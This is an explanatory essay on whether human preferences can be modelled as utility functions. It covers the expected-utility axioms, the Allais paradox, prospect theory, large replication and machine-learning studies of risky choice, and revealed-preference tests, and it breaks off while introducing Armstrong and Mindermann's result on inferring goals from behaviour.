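# Human preferences as utility functions: complexity, change, and the cost of maximising a single value

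## What does it mean to say that a person has a utility function?

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to model what people buy, save and insure, and philosophers use them to study what rational choice requires. For the classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, "utility" meant a quantity of pleasure or happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, most decision theorists today use the word only for a measure of preference, so A has more utility than B for someone if she prefers A to B. These preferences need not be selfish. If a father would rather die than let his child die, his utility function gives the child's survival a higher number than his own.

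On this modern reading, a person has a utility function if her preferences are orderly enough for numbers to describe them. How orderly they must be depends on whether she knows what her choices will lead to.

### From a ranking to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3, the higher number always belongs to the holiday she prefers. For any finite list of options, such numbers exist exactly when she can compare every pair of options and her ranking never runs in a circle. The proof is simple, since the options can then be lined up from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and the places numbered.

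The numbers 1, 2 and 300 would work just as well, as would any others in the same order. Such a function is ordinal, like the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which talc scores 1 and topaz 8. Topaz scratches talc, but that does not mean it is eight times as hard.

A person who knows what each choice will bring only needs to rank the outcomes. Under risk, she also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the chance of rain is 60% and a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10, staying dry with one has a utility of 5, and getting wet has a utility of 0. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, and leaving it yields 0.6 ×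 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. Averages of utilities are therefore meaningful only if the numbers also represent how far apart the outcomes are, which their order alone does not provide.

### The four axioms

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a person's utility function from their preferences between lotteries. Frank Ramsey had suggested an even stronger result in 1926, but without a full proof and with much less influence. A lottery, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, is any option whose outcomes have known probabilities. This covers far more than gambling. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, applies the theory to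 a surgical operation that has succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result rests on four conditions, or axioms.

The first is completeness, which means that given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. People can usually do this when comparing two pension plans, but someone comparing a cure for cancer with an end to poverty may have no answer, which is different from finding the two equally good. Many philosophers doubt that a rational person must have one.

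Transitivity requires that if she likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, then she likes tea at least as much as water. The usual defence of this requirement is that someone who violates it can lose money by making trades he prefers. Suppose a man prefers a pear to an apple, an orange to a pear, and an apple to an orange. If he starts with an apple, he will trade it for a pear, trade the pear for an orange, and then pay a few pence to swap the orange for an apple. He then has an apple again but a few pence less, and the trades can be repeated.

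Continuity requires that, when one outcome lies between a better one and a worse one, some gamble on the better and the worse is exactly as good, for this person, as having the middle one for certain. This means no outcome is so terrible that she would refuse every gamble that includes it, however small its probability. Most people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, although crossing carries a very small chance of death. This counts against the common objection that "I would never stake my life for $10."

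Independence is the least obvious of the four. Suppose a customer prefers tea to coffee, but the café's kettle is unreliable, so whatever she orders, she has an even chance of getting water instead. Independence requires that she still order tea. More generally, if two lotteries share the same chance of the same outcome, that shared part should not affect which she prefers. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, describes the economist Paul Samuelson's 1952 defence of the axiom. If a coin toss decides whether the shared outcome happens, her choice matters only when it does not, so she can choose as if it will not. The possible outcomes also cannot improve one another, as bread improves butter, because she will get only one of them. Independence has attracted more criticism than the other axioms, partly because many people make choices that violate it.

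Stefánsson adds a fifth condition, which textbooks often leave implicit, that only the final probabilities matter, not how they are reached. For example, a person must value a bet that pays £5,000 for tossing three heads in a row exactly as much as one that pays £5,000 for drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of eight, because the chance of winning each is one in eight. Anyone who values the coin bet more because they enjoy the suspense of the second and third toss violates this condition.

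The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some function assigns each outcome a number, its utility, such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved, rather than assumed, that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks lotteries as if weighing utilities by probabilities.

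The theorem also shows that a person's preferences determine everything about her utility function except its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely. If *u* is one function that fits her preferences, every other function that fits them has the form *a* × *u* + *b*, where *a* is positive. Temperature scales work the same way. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C in Fahrenheit as well as in Celsius, but it makes no sense to call 20°C twice as warm as 10°C, because the zero is a convention. Similarly, it makes sense to ask whether the gap in her utility between Amsterdam and Bangkok is larger than the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff, but not whether she likes one city twice as much as another.

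We cannot use her utility function to compare her with her neighbour either. Two people may have identical preferences over every lottery even if one thinks the three cities range from living hell to a dream come true, and the other thinks they range from bad to quite bad.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. Walkers and mountaineers mostly have to rely on their own beliefs about the weather. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave a longer list of axioms for such cases, from which both a person's probabilities and her utilities follow.

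### Measuring one utility

The proof suggests a way to measure utility. In the holiday example, we can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The traveller then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that gives her Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the ticket when *p* is close to 1 and Bangkok when it is close to 0. Continuity guarantees that there is a probability in between at which she is indifferent between the two.

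Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and the ticket at *p* = 3/4. The ticket's expected utility is then 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. If the measurer had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she had instead been indifferent at *p* = 1/10, Bangkok would be only slightly above Amsterdam, because a small chance of Cardiff would be enough to match it.

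The same method explains the umbrella example. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the middle outcome is halfway up the scale, so the walker would need at least a 50% chance of dry weather to leave the umbrella at home. With 8, 4 and 2, it is a third of the way up, so she would need only about 33%. The actual chance was 40%, so she would take the umbrella in the first case and leave it in the second. The two sets of numbers therefore describe two people with different preferences.

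### Several attributes at once

A holiday or a job is good or bad in several respects, called attributes, such as pay, free time, health and friendship. A trade-off rate is the amount of one attribute a person would give up for one more unit of another. The axioms do not limit how many attributes a utility function may include or determine the trade-off rates between them.

In an invented example with two attributes, a woman's utility from a job is the square root of her weekly pay in hundreds of pounds plus the square root of her weekly free hours. The first £100 of pay adds 1 to her utility, as do the next £300 and the £500 after that. Each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, so pay has diminishing marginal utility for her, as do free hours.

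Her trade-off rate depends on what she already has:

| Weekly pay | Free hours a week | Utility | What she would pay for one more free hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| £900 | 36 | 3 + 6 = 9 | about £50 |
| £400 | 64 | 2 + 8 = 10 | about £25 |

In the first job free time is scarce and money plentiful, so an hour is worth twice as much to her as in the second. No single exchange rate between money and time describes this woman, although one function does. (Adding the two square roots is a simplification. It treats the value of her pay as independent of her free time, when in life money is of less use to someone with no time to spend it.)

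Diminishing marginal utility also makes her cautious about risk. Suppose her free hours are fixed and she is offered an even chance of earning £100 or £900 a week. The average pay is £500, but the average utility of the pay is (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2, which is the utility of £400. She would therefore prefer any certain wage above £400 to the gamble. Daniel Bernoulli made the same point in 1738 with a lottery ticket that offered an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket, but a pauper could not.

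Some philosophers think this explanation of caution confuses how much a person values extra money with how she feels about gambling. Stefánsson describes two people who insist that every extra pound is worth the same to them but disagree about an even bet to win or lose £100, because one enjoys gambling and the other detests it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework can represent the second person's refusal only by giving her diminishing marginal utility for money, which she denies having. Economists have traditionally replied that this does not matter as long as the function predicts her choices. The strength of that reply depends on what someone means by saying that she has a utility function.

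### Three different claims

The most modest claim is that people choose as if they were maximising expected utility. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended it in 1948, in a passage that Starmer quotes. Their hypothesis was that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", not that anyone consults a utility curve before buying insurance. They held that the only proper test of the hypothesis was whether its predictions were accurate.

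A second, much stronger claim is that something in the brain represents the utilities, weighs them by probabilities and so produces the choice. The theorem alone does not support this claim. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have pointed out that being representable by a utility function is different from having one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility explains, the same preferences also fit a description on which the person fails to maximise expected utility and holds beliefs that break the laws of probability. Her choices alone cannot show which description is true. That would take evidence about her mental processes, which Friedman and Savage had ruled irrelevant to their own hypothesis.

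The modest claim may be too weak for explanation and advice, though. Stefánsson reports the complaint that economists often want to explain choices by their utility as well as describe them. If utility only summarises what a person chooses, "she chose it because it had the highest utility" explains nothing. Advice has the same problem, because an adviser who recommends an option for its high expected utility needs utilities that exist before the choice and independently of it. Both uses require something real in the person's mind, though the brain need not do calculations.

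The third claim is normative. It is that a rational person's preferences ought to obey the axioms, whatever people's preferences are actually like. This was the main concern of Savage's 1954 book, and the story of the apple and the pear and Samuelson's coin both relate to it. Under this claim, a person should maximise the whole function, which includes every attribute she cares about. The claim gives her no reason to maximise one attribute alone.

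Whether people should follow the axioms of expected utility theory is a separate question from whether they do. In 1952 Friedman and Savage argued that the axioms are so appealing on reflection that people probably do follow them. Starmer objects that people may not actually follow a principle that they would not deliberately violate. The inference would need separate evidence that people rarely act against principles they accept. Conversely, expected utility theory mispredicts many real decisions, but this does not settle how people should decide.

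Different evidence therefore bears on each claim. Experiments on how people choose between gambles test the claim about behaviour. How much that claim rules out also depends on whether a complicated enough utility function could fit any behaviour. If so, an observer would learn very little from a good fit, about the brain or anything else. Whether all of a person's values fit on one scale matters most to the normative claim, because someone can violate the completeness axiom without making any obvious mistake. For example, she may be unable to rank either of two careers above the other, yet not find them equally good. Changes of preference, including those a person works to bring about in herself, complicate all three claims, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns a single, fixed ranking.

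## Do people choose as expected utility theory predicts?

Friedman and Savage wanted to use predictions to test whether people choose as if they maximised expected utility. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave a set of choices to economists at a conference in Paris, and their answers did not fit the theory. They dismissed this as a simple irregularity. Few economists took an interest until the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built on Allais's work in 1979.

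### The Allais paradox

In the best-known version, a person chooses between 1A and 1B, and then between 2A and 2B:

| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 2A | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| 2B | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Many people choose 1A because they would hate to miss a guaranteed $1 million. They also choose 2B, because 10% and 11% seem almost the same and $5 million is much more than $1 million.

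No utility function allows both choices. Write *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who prefers 1A to 1B must have

*u*(1) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.89*u*(1) + 0.10*u*(5).

Subtracting 0.89*u*(1) from both sides leaves

0.11*u*(1) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5).

If she also prefers 2B to 2A, then

0.90*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5) > 0.89*u*(0) + 0.11*u*(1),

and subtracting 0.89*u*(0) from both sides leaves

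0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1).

This reverses the inequality from the first choice. If we set *u*(0) at 0, the first choice implies that $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much to her as $1 million, and the second implies that it is worth more than that.

Under expected utility theory, a cautious person can choose 1A and 2A, and a bolder person can choose 1B and 2B, but choosing 1A and 2B violates the independence axiom. The two pairs differ only in the outcome that has an 89% chance in both gambles of a pair, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second.

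Allais thought it reasonable to choose both 1A and 2B. Someone who takes 1B and wins nothing has given up a certain million, whereas someone who takes 2B and wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway. A defender of the theory could treat "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome, but redescribing outcomes so freely risks making the theory fit any choice.

People may choose 1A because it is the only one of the four gambles that always pays something, rather than because its payoff is certain. To separate the two explanations, Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) added a pair in which both gambles were risky but only one could pay nothing. They found clear evidence that people avoid a chance of getting nothing, and little or no evidence that they especially value certainty.

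### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, keeps expected utility theory's idea that people weight the value of each outcome by its likelihood, but changes both the values and the weights.

In prospect theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people to imagine being $300 richer and then to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. They asked others to imagine being $500 richer and to choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. In both cases the sure option leaves a person $400 richer, and the gamble leaves her either $300 or $500 richer. Yet most people chose the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a more recent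 replication, the wording still made a large difference, but most people chose the sure option in both cases (84% with gains and 56% with losses).

Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Expected utility theory can explain caution about money only by diminishing marginal utility, and in 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation fails for small bets. Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich she was. Her next $110 must then be worth no more to her than the last $100 she has. Because marginal utility diminishes, that $100 is worth at most ten elevenths as much as her last $110. Each further $110 is therefore worth at most ten elevenths as much as the $110 before it. The series 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … adds up to 11, so no gain, however large, can be worth more than eleven times as much to her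 as the next $110. The same reasoning shows that losing $1,000 would lower her utility by more than that. She would have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a billion, which hardly anyone would do. Loss aversion explains why she refuses the small bet without implying that she would refuse the large one, because it does not require the value of money to fall so quickly as she gets richer.

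The third element is probability weighting. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, which would help to explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. The value of a gamble is

*V* = π(*p*₁) × *v*(*x*₁) + π(*p*₂) × *v*(*x*₂) + …

where each *x* is a gain or loss, *p* is its probability, *v* is its value and π turns the probability into a weight. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person's value for a gain is the number of dollars raised to the power 0.88. A loss has 2.25 times the value of an equal gain, with a minus sign. Their formula for the weights is

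π(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.06, and a 99% chance about 0.91.

A person is offered an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. The gain has a value of 150^0.88 = 82.2 and a weight of 0.421, which multiply to 34.6. The loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5 and a weight of 0.454, which multiply to −58.8. The total is −24.2, so she refuses the bet, although it would earn her $25 on average. She would accept only if the prize were above about $274.

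Probability weights also resolve the Allais paradox. For gains, the formula gives weights of 0.186 to a 10% chance, 0.195 to an 11% chance and 0.699 to an 89% chance. Choosing 1A then requires *v*(1) > 0.699*v*(1) + 0.186*v*(5), and choosing 2B requires 0.186*v*(5) > 0.195*v*(1). Both hold for anyone who values $5 million between about 1.05 and 1.6 times as much as $1 million. Expected utility theory left no room at all between the two conditions. (The power of 0.88 does not suit sums this large, since it makes $5 million worth about four times as much as $1 million.)

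### Large tests of the theories

Kahneman and Tversky originally used 20 choices, arranged in 13 comparisons, to show six kinds of departure from expected utility theory. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated the study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They gave everyone all the questions and changed only the currencies and amounts. They obtained the original result for 94% of the questions and 12 of the 13 comparisons, though some effects were smaller than in the 1979 study.

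The percentages of people choosing each option are less stable than these patterns. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* compared its participants with Ruggeri and colleagues' earlier Italian sample and found that answers differed on six of eight gambles. On one, 57% of its participants chose the safer option, compared with 31% of the earlier sample.

A replication of 20 questions also cannot show how well prospect theory predicts choices in general, because Kahneman and Tversky picked those questions to expose expected utility theory's failures. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* by collecting online choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles. They paid each participant according to one randomly selected choice.

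They did not test particular formulas for utility. Instead, they used neural networks, which are flexible functions that a computer fits to data, to find the best formula that each theory allows. For expected utility theory, the network could choose any utility function but had to multiply utilities by the true probabilities. For prospect theory, it could also choose the weights. The researchers trained each model on about 9,000 pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose:

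| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with the best utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with the best values and weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of two utility functions and two weighting functions | 84.15% |
| Network with no theory built in | 84.81% |

Expected utility theory does well on this measure, and prospect theory adds less than one percentage point. A larger gain comes from dropping the assumption, shared by both theories, that a gamble's value does not depend on what else is on offer. The mixture model switches between its functions according to the outcomes of both gambles, and one of its utility functions is loss averse while the other is not. If a gamble's value depends on the gamble it is compared with, no single list of utilities can describe people's choices.

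Part of this result may reflect how carefully the participants were choosing. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested whether models trained on the 2021 online data could predict the results of laboratory experiments in Israel, and vice versa. Both kinds of model predicted badly. The average squared error of a network trained on the laboratory data rose about fivefold when it predicted the online choices. On new laboratory problems, the error of a network trained on the online data was three to four times that of the network trained on the laboratory data.

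People in the laboratory and people online differed most when one gamble was plainly better. For example, a 90% chance of $96, with a 5% chance each of $14 and $12, is better than an 85% chance of $96, with a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12. The first gamble gives at least as high a chance of winning any given amount or more, so anyone who prefers more money should choose it. In the laboratory, between 84% and 100% of people chose the better gamble in nearly all such problems. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

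Thomas and colleagues suspected that online participants had chosen less carefully. They took the network trained on laboratory data, assumed that 27.6% of the online participants had guessed at random, and added some noise to everyone else's choices. This closed more than half of the gap. A model that fits the online data closely has therefore probably learned some carelessness along with people's preferences, although this result does not prove that a quarter of the participants guessed.

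Theory helps with this problem by limiting what a model can learn from any single dataset. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) combines theory with machine learning in a model called BEAST-GB. BEAST is a psychological theory in which people estimate each gamble's average payoff and also imagine a few possible results, often asking which option is more likely to turn out better. A machine-learning program learns to combine BEAST's prediction with the features of the gambles and the psychological ideas behind BEAST. BEAST-GB won CPC18, a prediction competition with data on 694,500 choices by 926 people.

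In a 2024 preprint, Plonsky and colleagues scored models on a scale where 0% means guessing and 100% means a perfect prediction of the share of people who choose each option. BEAST-GB scored above 92% on each of three large datasets. On the one that combined 15 experiments with simple gambles, BEAST-GB scored 94.8%, the best version of prospect theory scored 93.8%, and BEAST alone scored 36%. When BEAST-GB was trained on 14 of those experiments and tested on the remaining one each time, it averaged 85.3%.

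These scores measure how well a theory predicts a group's choices, not how any individual decides. A person may follow a few simple rules instead of weighing values. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) listed such rules, including choosing the gamble with the better most likely payoff and avoiding the largest missed gain. He measured how well a few rules explained each person's choices, and did the same for choices simulated from prospect theory fitted to that person. In the CPC18 data, 61.5% of 686 people followed a few rules more closely than prospect theory predicts. However, the average difference was small, and the figure fell to 23% when Seror allowed for which gambles people received. In a different experiment it was 14%. Some people may well choose by rules, but the evidence does not support the claim that most do.

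### Consistency with some utility function

All these tests concern particular theories of risk. An older method, revealed preference, checks whether any utility function at all could fit a person's choices. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) applied it to nearly 1,200 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided tokens between a blue and a red account, and the computer randomly picked which account paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round.

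Suppose that in one round a man can have up to 100 blue tokens or 50 red ones, so each red token costs him two blue. He chooses 20 blue and 40 red. In another round he can have up to 50 blue or 100 red, and he chooses 40 blue and 20 red. In the first round he could have had 40 blue and 20 red for 80% of his budget, so he must prefer what he chose. In the second he could have had 20 blue and 40 red for 80% of his budget, so he must have the opposite preference. His preferences form a circle, and no utility function that rises with the number of tokens can fit both choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a person's choices contain no such circles, of any length, some utility function fits all of them.

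Economists score consistency by how far they would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove every contradiction. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The man in the example scores 0.80, because his contradiction disappears once his budgets fall to 80% of their original size. The average in Choi and colleagues' experiment was about 0.88. Most people were not perfectly consistent, but their mistakes typically wasted only a modest part of the budget.

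The scores varied widely. According to Choi and colleagues, people with higher incomes and more education scored higher than others, men higher than women, and the young higher than the old. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes, education and families. This suggests that low scores reflect more than a poor grasp of an unfamiliar game, though it does not prove that consistency makes people rich.

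Passing this test is much easier than obeying the axioms of expected utility theory. Someone could divide the tokens with perfect consistency and still choose 1A and 2B. The test also shows only whether choices are consistent with each other, not whether the person held the preferences before the experimenters asked about them.

### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's rankings of two gambles can depend on whether they choose between them or price them. For example, many people choose a safe gamble with a 90% chance of $10 over a long shot with a 10% chance of $90, but set a higher price on the long shot. If a woman chooses the safe gamble but would sell it for $7 and the long shot for $12, then she prefers the safe gamble to the long shot, values the long shot the same as $12, prefers $12 to $7, and values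 $7 the same as the safe gamble. Her preferences run in a circle, like those of the man with the apple and the pear.

The usual explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amount of money at stake, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. It is unclear which answer gives her real preference. Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind.

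Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this idea in 2003 with arbitrary numbers. They asked business students to write the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars and say whether they would buy each of six products at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, and some actually bought the products. Students with numbers in the upper half offered between 57% and 107% more than those in the lower half. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

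Yet the students' offers made sense in relation to one another. Almost all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a computer trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. In another experiment, the researchers paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents later demanded about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents demanded about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". People know roughly how much better or worse one thing is than another, but the overall level of their prices can depend on an arbitrary starting figure.

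This limits what the budget experiment can show. A student who based her price for the keyboard on her social security number, and then priced everything else sensibly in relation to it, could pass a consistency test. A utility function would fit her answers, but a different social security number would have produced a different function.

It is uncertain how strongly such irrelevant numbers affect people. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods and gambles. In 2014 Maniadis and two other colleagues repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. People probably have firmer ideas about prices for things they often buy than for an unfamiliar noise.

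### Experience and real money

Defenders of expected utility theory often reply that the anomalies arise because people are answering strange questions with nothing at stake, and that real money and practice would make their choices fit the theory.

Research on the Allais paradox gives this reply some support. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. John List and Michael Haigh found in 2005 that professional traders also show it less often than students do.

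The common-ratio effect, a similar pattern, also depends on the experiment's design. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under expected utility theory anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first pair should also prefer it in the second. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) examined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that the effect varied systematically with how experimenters set up the choices.

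But the fragility of the Allais paradox doesn't mean that people follow the theory. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that some designs reverse the paradox, so that people tend to choose 1B and 2A, which violates independence just as much. The paradox is also more common when experimenters list the final chance of each prize than when they describe the same gamble in stages, which conflicts with the condition that only the final probabilities matter.

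Paying people real money does not remove the other anomalies either. Peterson and colleagues paid their participants, and the model with no theory built in still predicted their choices better than any utility function could. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals came from careless answers, so they paid people for their decisions, but the reversals persisted.

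Practice can help when mistakes are costly and easy to notice. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people whose choices conflicted with the prices they set, taking a little money from them in each cycle of trades. The inconsistencies almost disappeared after a few trades. Few decisions outside the laboratory give such quick feedback, so someone who chooses a career or a pension inconsistently may never notice the mistake.

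Even quick feedback does not always lead people to choose as expected utility theory predicts. In the CPC18 experiments, participants faced each problem 25 times, and from the sixth time on they saw what both options had paid. People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they only read a description of a gamble, but too little when they learn from repeated results. A prize with a 1% chance will usually not appear in 20 rounds, so people who rely on what they have seen may come to treat it as impossible.

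## Can a complicated enough utility function fit any behaviour?

A utility function can fit any behaviour if it can assign values to anything. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, Kaj Sotala conceded that an "insanely complex" utility function could model anyone's preferences. He added that infinitely many other models could too, and that what matters is which model is most useful and least misleading. One reader replied that the function need not be complex, and described a very simple way to build one.

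### A function that fits everything

A utility function can assign 1 to whatever a person does at each moment and 0 to everything else she could have done. She then always maximises her utility. If she buys tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, each purchase has utility 1 on its day. By the same method, the man who trades his apple for a pear, the pear for an orange, and then pays to get the apple back is maximising utility at every step, as is anyone who chooses 1A and 2B in the Allais paradox. A falling stone also maximises utility if falling is assigned utility 1.

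We can fill in this function only if we already know what the person does, so on Sunday we can't use it to predict whether she will buy tea on Monday. Its defender pointed out that another model of her behaviour could supply the acts in advance. We would use that model to predict what she will do, give that act utility 1, and then predict that she will choose the act with the highest utility. This does produce a prediction, but it is the same one the other model makes without the utilities.

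The experiment with blue and red tokens avoids this problem because it restricts the function. Each combination of tokens must have the same utility in every round, and more tokens must have a higher utility than fewer. Some people's choices fit no function that meets both conditions. If "40 blue and 20 red in round two" could have its own utility, nobody could fail the test.

### Redescribing outcomes

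A subtler way to protect expected utility theory is to redefine the outcomes. In the Allais paradox, we can treat winning nothing in 1B as "nothing, with regret" and give it its own utility, *r*. Choosing 1A and 2B then no longer violates independence, because winning nothing in 1B is now a different outcome from winning nothing in 2B.

For example, let plain nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2. Gamble 2B is then worth 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12, more than the 0.11 that 2A is worth. Gamble 1A is worth 1, and 1B is worth 0.89 + 0.12 + 0.01*r*, or 1.01 + 0.01*r*. She prefers 1A if *r* is below −1, which means the regret must lower her utility by more than $1 million would raise it.

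We can test this explanation if *r* stays the same across choices. If *r* is −2, she should swap a guaranteed $1 million for a gamble on $5 million only when the chance of getting nothing is below about 6%. Without regret, she would accept a chance of up to about 17%. But if we can choose a new *r* after every decision, regret will explain anything she does.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome asked which redescriptions are legitimate. He imagined a man, Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers climbing to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, so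 his preferences are not circular.

But the man with the apple, the pear and the orange could say something similar, and then transitivity would rule out nothing. Broome answered that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, but having an apple after turning down a pear, rather than after turning down an orange, probably isn't. This lets transitivity rule out some preferences again, but we must now decide what it is rational to care about before we can apply the axioms.

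Redescription also causes trouble for the completeness axiom, which requires a person to be able to compare any two lotteries. The lotteries now include some with the prize "nothing, with regret at having turned down a certain million", although no certain million was on offer. Nobody could offer her such a lottery, so no choice could show how she ranks it.

### What makes a utility function informative

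It is hard to find a general rule that separates reasonable utility functions from empty ones. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* tried three. Allowing only simple functions would exclude human values, which are complicated. Allowing only functions of the present state of the world would exclude the values of anyone who would prevent past suffering if they could. Allowing only functions that a human can understand would exclude the values of an octopus.

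In practice, researchers restrict the utility function to suit their question and then test whether it predicts new choices. Peterson and colleagues' function, for example, had to give an amount of money the same utility in every gamble, and it predicted choices between new gambles fairly well. A function that labels acts could not have predicted those choices, because acts that nobody has yet performed have no labels.

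Some of Sotala's readers defended utility functions by pointing to economics, where simple ones correctly predict that people buy less of something when its price rises and that rent controls cause shortages. The first prediction is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that people who chose at random from what they could afford would also, on average, buy less of a good when its price rose, because they could no longer afford as much of it.

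Sotala suggested a rival, decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. It says that a person's attention moves back and forth between the possible results of each option, and support for the options builds up until support for one reaches a threshold. Someone in a hurry has a low threshold and often sticks with what she has, but with more time she is more likely to find a better option. An ordinary utility function doesn't predict how long a decision takes. Sotala had come across the theory only two days earlier and did not vouch for it. He also agreed that utility functions are sometimes a useful simplification.

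Utility functions also allow comparisons between people, or between people and machines, as long as the functions cover the same outcomes. Comparing two walkers' functions, for instance, can show that one needs a better chance of dry weather than the other before she will leave her umbrella at home. Functions that merely assign 1 to whatever their owners do don't reveal such differences.

### Separating goals from mistakes

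Even a model that predicts every choice may not reveal what a person wants, because people make mistakes. Thomas and colleagues, for example, had difficulty telling whether their online participants had unusual preferences or were choosing carelessly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a goal and a planner. The goal is a function that scores each action in each situation. The planner turns the goal into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, every goal fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the goal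 is.

Suppose that every Sunday a woman could phone her brother or watch television, and she always watches television. Three explanations fit perfectly:

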